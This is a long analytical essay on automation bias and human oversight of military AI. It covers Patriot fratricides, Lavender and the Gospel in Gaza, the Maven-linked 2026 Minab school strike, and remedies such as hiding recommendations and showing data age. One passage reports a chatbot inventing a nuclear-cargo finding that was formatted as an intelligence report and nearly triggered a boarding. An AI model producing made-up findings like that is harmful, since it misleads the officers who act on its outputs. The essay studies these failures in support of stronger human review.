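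The display only partly explains the shootdown. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat, and later criticised Rogers for being too aggressive. In 1992 Newsweek reported that Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, which the Navy had not told the public. If Rogers had not pursued the gunboats, his crew would have had more time and less reason to expect an attack.

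### Two friendly aircraft

The Patriot cases in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are much closer to automation bias. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic identification signals, probably because the jet's equipment had failed.

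The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that they fired because they genuinely believed a missile was heading for them. It also found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that training had concentrated on generic threats rather than those Iraq was likely to pose. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what other units could see.

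On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had shown a false track of a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, a headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the missiles fired without a separate human decision. If those accounts are right, the case is only partly about decision support, because the people involved accepted the false track but may not have realised that readying the launchers would be enough to fire them.

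In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically. The crews made commission errors, meaning they acted on incorrect output from the software. But the Army had trained them to trust it, so the Army's choices explain the errors better than any personal tendency to defer to machines.

The board also noted how many chances there were for a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made three million observations and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in every 500,000, there would be six false warnings. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so six of 15 warnings, or 40 per cent, would be false even though the software almost never misidentified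 an aircraft.

An operator who had seen the software perform well in tests would find that hard to believe. The right response would also be unclear with only a minute to decide, since the missile would be real six times in ten. A list of the aircraft due to return through the area would have helped more than general advice to be sceptical.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israeli officers who used AI in Gaza have said they knew the software made mistakes and accepted them. The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack, and another called Lavender to identify people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, in 2024.

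At one point Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human", according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. +972 reported that officers mostly used those seconds to check that the target was a man. That check would catch the error if the target was a woman using a militant's phone, but not if he was a policeman or a cousin with the same name.

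The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were wrongly on it. The true rate may have been different, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate and the result depends on who counts as a member. Officers might disagree, for example, about whether a man who once drove for Hamas belonged on the list.

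The army rejects this account. It says it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Some later reporting also disputes that reviews typically took seconds. Both accounts could be partly true, since directives describe what analysts should do, and practice may have varied between units and over the course of the war. For some targets, the twenty seconds might also have been only the last step, after other people had spent longer on them.

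If the officers' account is accurate, their mistakes were commission errors, but automation bias only partly explains them. One source who defended Lavender said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant carefully, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". This source knew the software could be wrong. Commanders had decided to accept the mistakes in exchange for speed, and warning analysts about automation bias would not have changed that decision.

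The shortage of time was also partly a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, 50 analysts working eight-hour days could review the list in about a month. The longer reviews would have delayed some attacks, but most of the men were junior, and delaying an attack on them would usually have mattered less than delaying one on a launcher about to fire.

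The Gospel raised the number of targets even more sharply. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said it had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, when analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. At 100 a day for a year, the army would have needed 730 times as many reviewers to give each target the same attention. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that the system had records of what was a target but not of what analysts had examined and rejected. Without those rejections, it would be harder for the software to learn to recognize buildings that were not targets.

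Deference cannot explain all the civilian deaths linked to these systems. +972's sources said the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and often struck these men at home with unguided bombs. The army says it assesses proportionality for each strike. If the sources are right, many civilians would have died even if Lavender had identified every man correctly, because their deaths resulted from the rules about whom to attack, where and with what weapons.

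### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report On U.S. Bombing* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, gives a higher toll of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

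The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016. US records still listed the school as a military facility.

An American intelligence analyst had noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, the analyst recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine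 (2026) describes these reviews as repeated revalidation of the school as a legitimate target.

Planners used seven-year-old images, but even old images contained clues that the site was a school. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, notes that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. To recognise these clues, someone would have had to consider that the site might be a school.

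People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced the team's role.

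Officials also said that some of the staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on each target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, some users were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job, and each side could have assumed that the other was checking the intelligence.

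### A missing alert or a bad record

Reporters have offered two main explanations for the strike. One is that the target database was wrong and would have misled anyone who used it. The other is that staff made an omission error by assuming the record was current because Maven issued no warning.

The evidence for the first is stronger. The record was wrong years before the war, and the reviewers who missed the mistake were presumably not working in wartime haste. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and had several layers, according to CNN's report as republished in Egypt Independent. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that in March officials told the New York Times that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology, and called it "human error in wartime".

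In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select and prepare in advance. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this building would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might well have prevented the strike, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which even appeared in a list of Iranian businesses.

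Maven's "recommendation" could mean that a model analyzed the evidence and classified the site as military, or that the software retrieved an existing record, sorted it by priority and displayed it with hundreds of others. In the second case, the school could also have ended up on a list made with an ordinary spreadsheet. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model then connected to Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

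Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures do not settle the question, because they only measure how well things such as vehicles are recognised in images. A model could recognise every building in Minab and still pass on a database entry that gives the wrong use for one of them.

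Whether the staff made an omission error depends on what they would have done without Maven. Suppose an officer opens a file marked "naval facility" and sees an image from 2019. Without the platform, the officer might request a new image because they couldn't count on anyone else to check. With it, they might not, assuming that software drawing on so many sources would have raised an alert if anything was wrong. That would be an omission error, and the bad record would be only part of the cause.

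Maven could not have warned anyone about the 2019 note if it had no access to the tool that contained it. But a warning about an image's age requires only the image's date, so an alert such as "no new image for seven years" was possible even with disconnected databases. That alert would not have revealed the school by itself. The staff who expected some kind of flag were mistaken about the product, but their expectation was reasonable.

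No public evidence shows that the people who held this belief handled the school as a target. If they worked on other targets, their belief is worrying but does not explain this strike. The accounts are also anonymous, and officials have reasons to shift blame, either to the software, which can protect commanders who approved the list, or to the database, which can protect a technology programme that the Pentagon wants to expand. The best-supported conclusion is that a bad record was the main cause and that reliance on Maven may have removed one of the last chances to notice the error.

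David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Few critics dispute that, but if the approving officers saw only the old record and had no time to ask for more, their review was nominal. They could probably have ordered a new image, though, for a fixed building on a list prepared before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions.

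Publishing the inquiry's findings might resolve some of this. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, but they were still unpublished on 23 October. Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By July, leaders had also not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

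### The pace in Iran

Speed is an obvious possible cause of what happened in Minab. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. They included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial ones. The pace was even faster in the first hours, averaging one strike every 48 seconds according to the figure in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

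Those 48 seconds don't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because several people can review different targets at once and planners had prepared many of the sites years earlier. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally also look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An optional process called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting.

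The more serious shortage of time may have come before the war. Officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before it, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites the Washington Post. Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The naval base was also a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iran's missiles and on other countries.

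Checking the first day's list would have been a large job, but possible. The Decoder puts the list at roughly 1,000 targets. If comparing each target with a recent image took 30 minutes, the work would take 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 trained analysts. Finding 50 might have been difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined sharply as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

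This indirectly supports the critics' worry about speed. Maven made it possible to assemble a long list quickly, but checking old records still required people and current images. An army that builds its list faster with the same few analysts will strike more targets from old records, even if everyone reads the software's output carefully.

### A ship with no nuclear cargo

During the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a finding that a chatbot had made up. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the military, warning that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, traced the false finding to an analyst's query to a chatbot. AI then put it into the format of a standard intelligence report.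 The military called off the boarding shortly before it was due to begin.

The analyst and everyone who acted on the report made commission errors, though the later readers may not have known that they were relying on AI. Experienced readers take a standard format as a sign that a claim has probably gone through the usual process. An officer would treat a chatbot's answer in a text window with some suspicion, but the same sentence under the usual headings looks like the work of a trained analyst with sources. Using AI to format a report is harmless in itself, but in this case it removed a useful warning.

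Circulation can add to the problem, because if five offices repeat the claim, a sixth may count five separate reports instead of one. People pass on alarming claims more quickly, so a claim about a nuclear cargo would spread especially fast.

A supporter of adoption can say that the system worked. The software made a well-known kind of mistake, people found it before anyone boarded the ship, and nobody died. Intelligence agencies also produced false reports before chatbots existed, and the proper defence has always been to check the sources before acting. On this view, the ship incident ended better than Minab because somebody questioned the record in time.

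But the check came shortly before the operation, when the military had already put plans in motion. A boarding party could have met armed resistance or provoked a confrontation with China. Next time, the warning could easily come after the operation. The mistake would have been easiest to stop at the analyst's desk, where one person could have asked which document mentioned the cargo.

The right reading depends on how many other false reports there were. Suppose such reports pass through four checks, each catching 60 per cent of those that reach it. Of 100 false reports, about six would reach the last check, and two or three would get through. If each check caught only 10 per cent, 73 would reach the last one and about 66 would get through. In both cases the public would see a false report caught at the last check, but only in the first would most false reports have been caught earlier.

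Although the operation was stopped late, at least one person could trace the report's claim and had enough authority to halt an operation already under way. In Minab, nobody seems to have traced the claim or stopped the operation, and the analyst who knew about the school had no effective way to change the target record.

### The approvals nobody examines

These cases became public because people died or an operation nearly went wrong. Journalists usually have nothing to investigate when an analyst rejects a false label, or when an officer approves a correct recommendation without reading it. Five failures therefore cannot show how often people defer, or whether they make more mistakes with the software than without it.

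Two headquarters could each approve 10,000 strike recommendations, five of them wrong, after very different levels of review. Officers at the first might examine every file and stop another 50 bad strikes, while those at the second examine none and rely on software that made only five bad recommendations. Outsiders would learn of five bad strikes at each and might conclude that both had the same problem, although the second would be in much greater danger if the enemy changed its behaviour.

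Armed forces may not know which strikes involved AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, killing a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

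When Airwars and the Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not cover the technology used to select the target. Without that information, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

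Hindsight also distorts these cases. An analyst who has seen painted walls on a hundred barracks may have had less reason to notice one on a school than investigators who already know what the building was. The same applies to the airliner's altitude and the Tornado's flight path. A fair test would mix the original files with ordinary ones, give them to officers who do not know the outcomes, and see how many they question.

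Even so, a single case can refute a general claim, and three cases challenge the claim that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard. In the Vincennes case, accurate data and a human decision did not prevent a disaster. In the Tornado case, an operator had the power to hold fire but did not use it. In Minab, people had the correct information but could not get it to the commander.

To estimate how often such failures happen, an armed force would have to examine strikes that nobody complained about. It could choose 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran at random and check each against later evidence. If all 300 matched the records, an error rate above 1 per cent would be unlikely, but there could still have been up to 130 mistaken strikes.

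## Whether logistics can be kept apart from the use of force

Many people who distrust AI in targeting are comfortable with it in a supply depot. Directive 3000.09 draws a similar line by regulating weapons and excluding unarmed platforms. If the two kinds of work were separate, armed forces could adopt logistics software quickly and save their most careful review for strikes.

There are good reasons to distinguish logistics from the use of force. A mechanic can remove an alternator that a truck didn't need, but a missile strike can't be undone. People also tend to notice logistics errors sooner. A unit that gets the wrong tyres will complain when it opens the crate, and each complaint helps staff learn how far to trust the software. A late delivery may put people at risk, but nobody intends it to hurt them, and deliberate killing is usually harder to justify than exposing people to a risk.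 Volunteer soldiers have also accepted some risk, unlike civilians near a target.

Most decisions about spare parts are easier to reverse than a strike, but some logistics decisions are just as final, and some contribute to a strike.

### Blood, helicopters and shells

If two aid stations request the last ten units of blood and software recommends sending them to the nearer one, the officer who agrees is making a supply decision that may also determine which patients live. Sending the only evacuation helicopter, or choosing which of two units under attack gets the remaining shells, may also determine who survives. The US Army has been planning for such uses since at least 2022, when it set out a roadmap that included digital assistants to prioritise patients when supplies or specialists are scarce, according to *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine*.

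DARPA has studied decisions of this kind in a programme called *In the Moment*. Its web page says the aim is to find out whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to an AI that is aligned with them as individuals. The first phase used dilemmas in battlefield triage (deciding whom to treat first) on which experts disagree. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for aligning language models with a person's values, gives an example in which one of the patients is a thief with the worse injuries. An unaligned model treats the thief first because of those injuries. The researchers can set another version to give more weight to what each patient deserves.

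The method starts by testing the medic. The scenarios in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, measure how much weight a person gives to patients' responsibility for what happened, their membership of the medic's unit, the medic's own safety, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. A language model then scores each possible action against such attributes, and a separate statistical model turns the scores into a recommendation, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the companies that built the software.

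McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants saw decisions from AIs that resembled them to varying degrees and rated their trust in each AI. Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned AI or a standard one, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This shows a clear preference between the two AIs, but it does not show how often medics would hand over a decision they could make themselves.

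British and American scientists ran a related trial at two sites in England in October 2025. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, described it in March 2026 in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, without publishing its findings. Medics judged whether they would delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this kept attitudes to machines from affecting their answers, but the trial therefore can't show how medics would treat a system they knew to be software.

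The programme measures trust as willingness to delegate, a definition that Turek (2024) gives in a paper on its aims. According to Kitware, DARPA wants the share of decisions that people delegate to rise from 60 per cent in the first phase to 85 per cent in the second, which concerns cybersecurity. That share could rise through more deference as easily as through better judgement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate should weigh an AI's values, its accuracy and the actions available to it. For example, a medic who likes an AI because it shares her priorities may not notice that it has misread a patient's blood pressure.

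It may also be wrong in itself for an AI to share a medic's priorities. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. If a medic wanted to treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy, an AI aligned with the medic would recommend breaking the law. So triage, like targeting, needs rules set by someone other than the person using the software.

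### Where a supply figure ends up

Logistics software can also affect the use of force without recommending a target. Croxton reports that during the war with Iran, the Pentagon found it lacked a good way to check its plans against the munitions it would have over 90 days. Once planners can make that check, they will judge which operations are possible partly from a forecast of stocks.

Suppose a force has 900 guided bombs and its software predicts that it will use 30 a day. A commander approves a 28-day air campaign, which should leave 60 to spare. If the real rate is 45 a day, the bombs run out on day 20. The commander must then stop or carry on with less precise weapons, which would probably kill more civilians. An error in the other direction could also do harm, because planners who wrongly believed they had only two weeks of bombs might reject a slower campaign that allowed more time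 to check each target.

A chatbot's summary of a document can also pass from logistics into a decision about force. If a port clerk asks a chatbot to summarise a cargo manifest and it turns "steel tubes and valves" into "centrifuge parts", the mistake is harmless, because the clerk only wants to know which crane to use. In an intelligence report, the same words could become a reason to board the ship. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false finding about its cargo.

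### One platform for many functions

Separate computer systems used to keep supply and targeting somewhat apart, and the Pentagon is deliberately ending that separation. Maven has already replaced several of these systems, and in September 2026 Cameron Stanley described the goal as a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions and the actions that follow. Croxton reports that the department is adding troop readiness, supply chains, budgets and simulations to a platform that began with intelligence and operations. Vincent quotes an administrative message that describes Maven as supporting "all Joint functions", a doctrinal term that covers both firing weapons and sustaining troops.

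Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Officials say they used the same platform to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

Merging systems has advantages. With a shared record, the analyst's correction about the school in Minab might have reached the people who needed it. Harper reports that Stanley also wants to know whether supply chains could sustain a war for months or years at the rate of the first weeks in Iran. Nobody can answer that with strike data alone. But an error in a supply record can now reach a strike planner without anyone having to retype it or ask what it means.

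In a March memo, the Pentagon promised that making Maven a formal programme would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Maven has many uses, and those standards will have to apply to each one, because a test showing that it retrieves fuel figures correctly does not show how well it labels buildings.

General chatbots make it even harder to sort software by department. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, in December 2025 to help with back-office work and other tasks. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) describes the portal's purpose as reducing drudge work. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about 500,000 of them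 nearly every day. Only about 80,000 were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. A day after Harper's report, Graham (2026) gave a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, so the official counts are inconsistent.

The portal offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and officials plan to put such models on secret and top-secret networks. The Department of War announced that staff had used the portal to build hundreds of thousands of AI agents within six months.

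The US military already uses generative AI for more than office work. *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, in the Washington Examiner, cites a Pentagon official who said the 18th Airborne Corps had used it to write operations orders for US Southern Command's region in about six weeks instead of nine to 12 months. Such orders direct large formations and may cover both supply and combat.

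PANDA answers only one kind of question about aircraft parts, so the Air Force can approve it for that purpose, whereas a chatbot will answer a question about travel expenses and then one about an enemy brigade. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* finds that trusting an AI with every problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its knowledge, conditions that are rarely met. Approving a chatbot for "logistics" or "office work" therefore gives little assurance unless users keep to those tasks.

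### Grading by consequence

Armed forces could instead decide how much oversight each output needs by asking what would happen if it were wrong. They would ask whether staff could undo the decision, how soon staff would notice the mistake, and who would be hurt. They would also ask whether the output will inform a decision about using force. The table gives typical answers for four outputs.

| Output | Can staff undo it? | When an error shows | Who bears the harm | Feeds a decision on force? |
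|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck part | Usually | Hours to weeks | Mostly the unit's budget, sometimes the crew | Rarely |
| Convoy route | Until the trucks leave, and partly afterwards | Usually the same day | Drivers, escorts and people along the road | Sometimes |
| Evacuation order | For a few minutes | Perhaps never | Wounded people | Rarely |
| Target list | Until the strike | Days to years, or never | People at or near the target | Always |

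Officials should usually set the level of oversight by the worst of the four answers. If they averaged the answers, an evacuation order might get only a light check because it doesn't involve force, even though a mistake could kill someone.

For an ordinary truck part, the mechanic's inspection and an occasional audit are enough. The Army wants a new AI maintenance tool to relieve soldiers of some "cognitive and administrative burden", as Nicholaus Saacks put it in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance — and maybe more* (2026), and requiring a second person to sign off on every filter would defeat that purpose. Brakes need more care, because the crew may discover an error only when the brakes fail on a steep road.

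Someone with recent knowledge of the road should check a convoy's route before the trucks leave. The planner should also ask whether the escorts will probably have to fight their way through, since the route would then help determine where force is used. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre. One wrong assumption in a tool of that size could misdirect many convoys at once.

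Sorting by department fails most clearly for decisions about whom to evacuate first. Suppose one site has two soldiers with internal bleeding and another has five with broken legs. Software that ranks sites by number of casualties sends the helicopter to the five. If a medic notices the mistake ten minutes into the flight, turning back will still delay help for the bleeding soldiers by at least 20 minutes. If nobody notices and one of the bleeding soldiers dies, the records may show only that the wound was fatal, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the helicopter had gone there first.

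People could also die during a long review, so most of the judgements have to be made beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a rescue in which a commander sets the limits and a machine carries out part of the work within them. Similarly, the commander and the senior medic could let software dispatch the helicopter immediately when only one site has called, but require a medic to decide when two sites need it at once.

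A target list needs the fullest review. Reviewers need recent evidence that the software did not use and enough time to reject an entry. Checks are also needed after a strike, because the people harmed may have no way to report an error.

Grading review by the type of output could save time, though supporters of fast adoption could object that it would spread the burdens of targeting to the rest of the military. If a headquarters gave ten minutes to each of 1,000 outputs a day, reviewers would need about 167 hours. If 900 of those outputs concerned truck parts and got 30 seconds each, 80 were routes that got five minutes each, 15 were evacuation orders that got four minutes each and five were targets that got two hours each, the total would fall to about 25 hours. Each target would get 12 times as much review time as under the uniform ten-minute rule.

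Software could do the sorting, but that would bring back the problem of omission errors. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a design in which AI agents identify morally important decisions, pass them to people and handle the rest. People can change how decisions are allocated, and the agents must explain the allocation. But a person with a full queue is unlikely to look for a decision that an agent wrongly classed as routine. It would be safer for people to grade each type of output in advance and let software raise a grade but never lower it.

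### When an output changes its use

An obvious weakness of grading outputs in advance is that staff can't always tell how they will be used. The port clerk had no reason to expect an intelligence officer to read the summary. A fuel forecast may sit unused for a week before commanders use it to decide whether an attack goes ahead. But if officials graded every output by its worst imaginable use, they would have to treat almost all of them as strictly as a target list.

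Records of origin could solve part of this problem. Each output would carry the date of its data, the model and version that produced it, the purpose it was checked for, and what it was checked against. When a planner copied a stock forecast into a campaign plan, the platform would show that a clerk had approved the figure for reordering and that nobody had tested it for wartime rates of use. The planner would then need a stricter check before relying on it. A merged platform makes this easier because it can keep the record attached as data moves between functions. People designing a British drone to help with battlefield triage have included traceability in their plans, according to *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*.

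The warnings would have to be rare, or staff would soon learn to dismiss them. Terrill reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, so if one page in 1,000 raised a warning, staff would get 6,000 a day. It would make more sense to warn people only when an output moves to a use with a higher grade.

Some outputs would still lose the record of where they came from. An officer who tells a briefing that fuel will last nine days passes on only the number, and a language model may blend 30 documents into one sentence without showing which of them supports it. Armed forces could treat any claim without a known origin as unchecked and require someone to trace it before it supports a decision on force. In the case of the ship's cargo, someone would have to find and read the manifest before anyone planned a boarding.

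## Whether design, training and organisation can reduce deference

A rule about when to check an output achieves little if the person checking tends to agree with the output anyway. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to change that tendency by redesigning the screen, training people or making them answer for their decisions, and adding a second check. They have tested most of these remedies on students, pilots, doctors and online workers.

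### Answering before the software does

One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has made a judgement. For example, an image analyst would label a vehicle before seeing the software's label. The analyst would not start from the software's label, and any disagreement would be obvious.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether interface design could reduce reliance on wrong AI advice, using a nutrition task with 199 online participants. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An army can order its staff to use an interface they dislike, but a hurried officer may enter any answer just to see the recommendation.

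A first answer also needs evidence behind it. Holbrook's participants identified each symbol before the robot spoke and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed, because they could not look again. Another risk arises when the person and the software make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts tended to side with AI advice that matched their own flawed estimates. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, although one might expect the opposite.

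Asking analysts to make their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation would cancel the time saved on drone video, because someone would have to watch the footage first. It is more practical for target files. A two-minute first look at each of 500 files would take about 17 hours. Reviewing a random tenth of them with the recommendation hidden would take less than two hours and would show how well analysts judge without the software.

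### Confidence, dates and forced checks

Displaying the software's confidence in its output takes almost no extra time. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this kind of display with 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence level updated from moment to moment. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

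Showing a confidence figure helps only if the figure is informative, and image classifiers can be very confident in a wrong label. A database entry may have no confidence figure at all, so a ten-year-old label such as "naval facility" looks as certain as a new one.

Showing the age of the data would help with that problem. If 400 of the 1,000 targets on a list had no image from the past year, a commander could set them aside until new images arrived. This would mainly take more satellite and drone time. The experiments on confidence displays did not test dates, so the argument for date warnings relies on incidents such as Minab.

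A screen can also require a check before it accepts an approval. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several designs with 108 people who made decisions about managing diabetes. Displays of the AI's confidence improved their performance. Questions from the AI made them reflect more but often made their decisions worse, apparently because the extra effort was too much. Short, concrete prompts therefore seem safer than general ones. The screen could require a reviewer to enter the date of the newest image and name one source that the software did not use. Being unable to name such a source would be a good reason to withhold approval. At 30 seconds each, these checks would add about eight hours of work per 1,000 recommendations.

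### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations from the software may make a system more acceptable to users, but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Many designers hope that such explanations will help people catch more errors.

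In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants judge reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

An explanation that makes reviewers accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, could be useful for engine alerts but dangerous for strikes. If software is right 950 times in 1,000 and an explanation raises acceptance of both kinds of recommendation by ten percentage points, reviewers accept 95 more right recommendations and 5 more wrong ones, so they make 90 fewer errors. With the illustrative weights used earlier for engine alerts, harm falls by 945 units. For strikes that can wait, where a wrong strike counts as 100 and a delayed valid one as 1, harm rises by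 405 units.

There is good evidence that explanations can help people work with AI. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) gave factory workers and radiologists heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI. Both groups did better than colleagues who saw only the AI's answer, and the factory workers' median error rate was a fifth as high. But *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of such maps, found that they often made no difference or made performance worse. When people had to judge the image itself, the maps usually helped only if the AI was right.

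The difference may lie partly in how easily people can use an explanation to check the answer. A heat map on a circuit board directs the worker to one spot, where they can see whether there is a scratch. A sentence saying that a building "fits the pattern of a command post" gives an analyst nothing to inspect. Court reviewers whose AI assistant supplied citations were faster and more accurate, which fits this account.

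In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people became more confident in an AI's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong. In the other, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, though the method had no overall advantage. A targeting screen could similarly show the best case that a building is a school beside the best case that it is a barracks. Romeo and Conti likewise want explanations that prompt people to verify the answer independently, because greater effort at verification has reduced complacency in experiments.

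### Practice with software that fails

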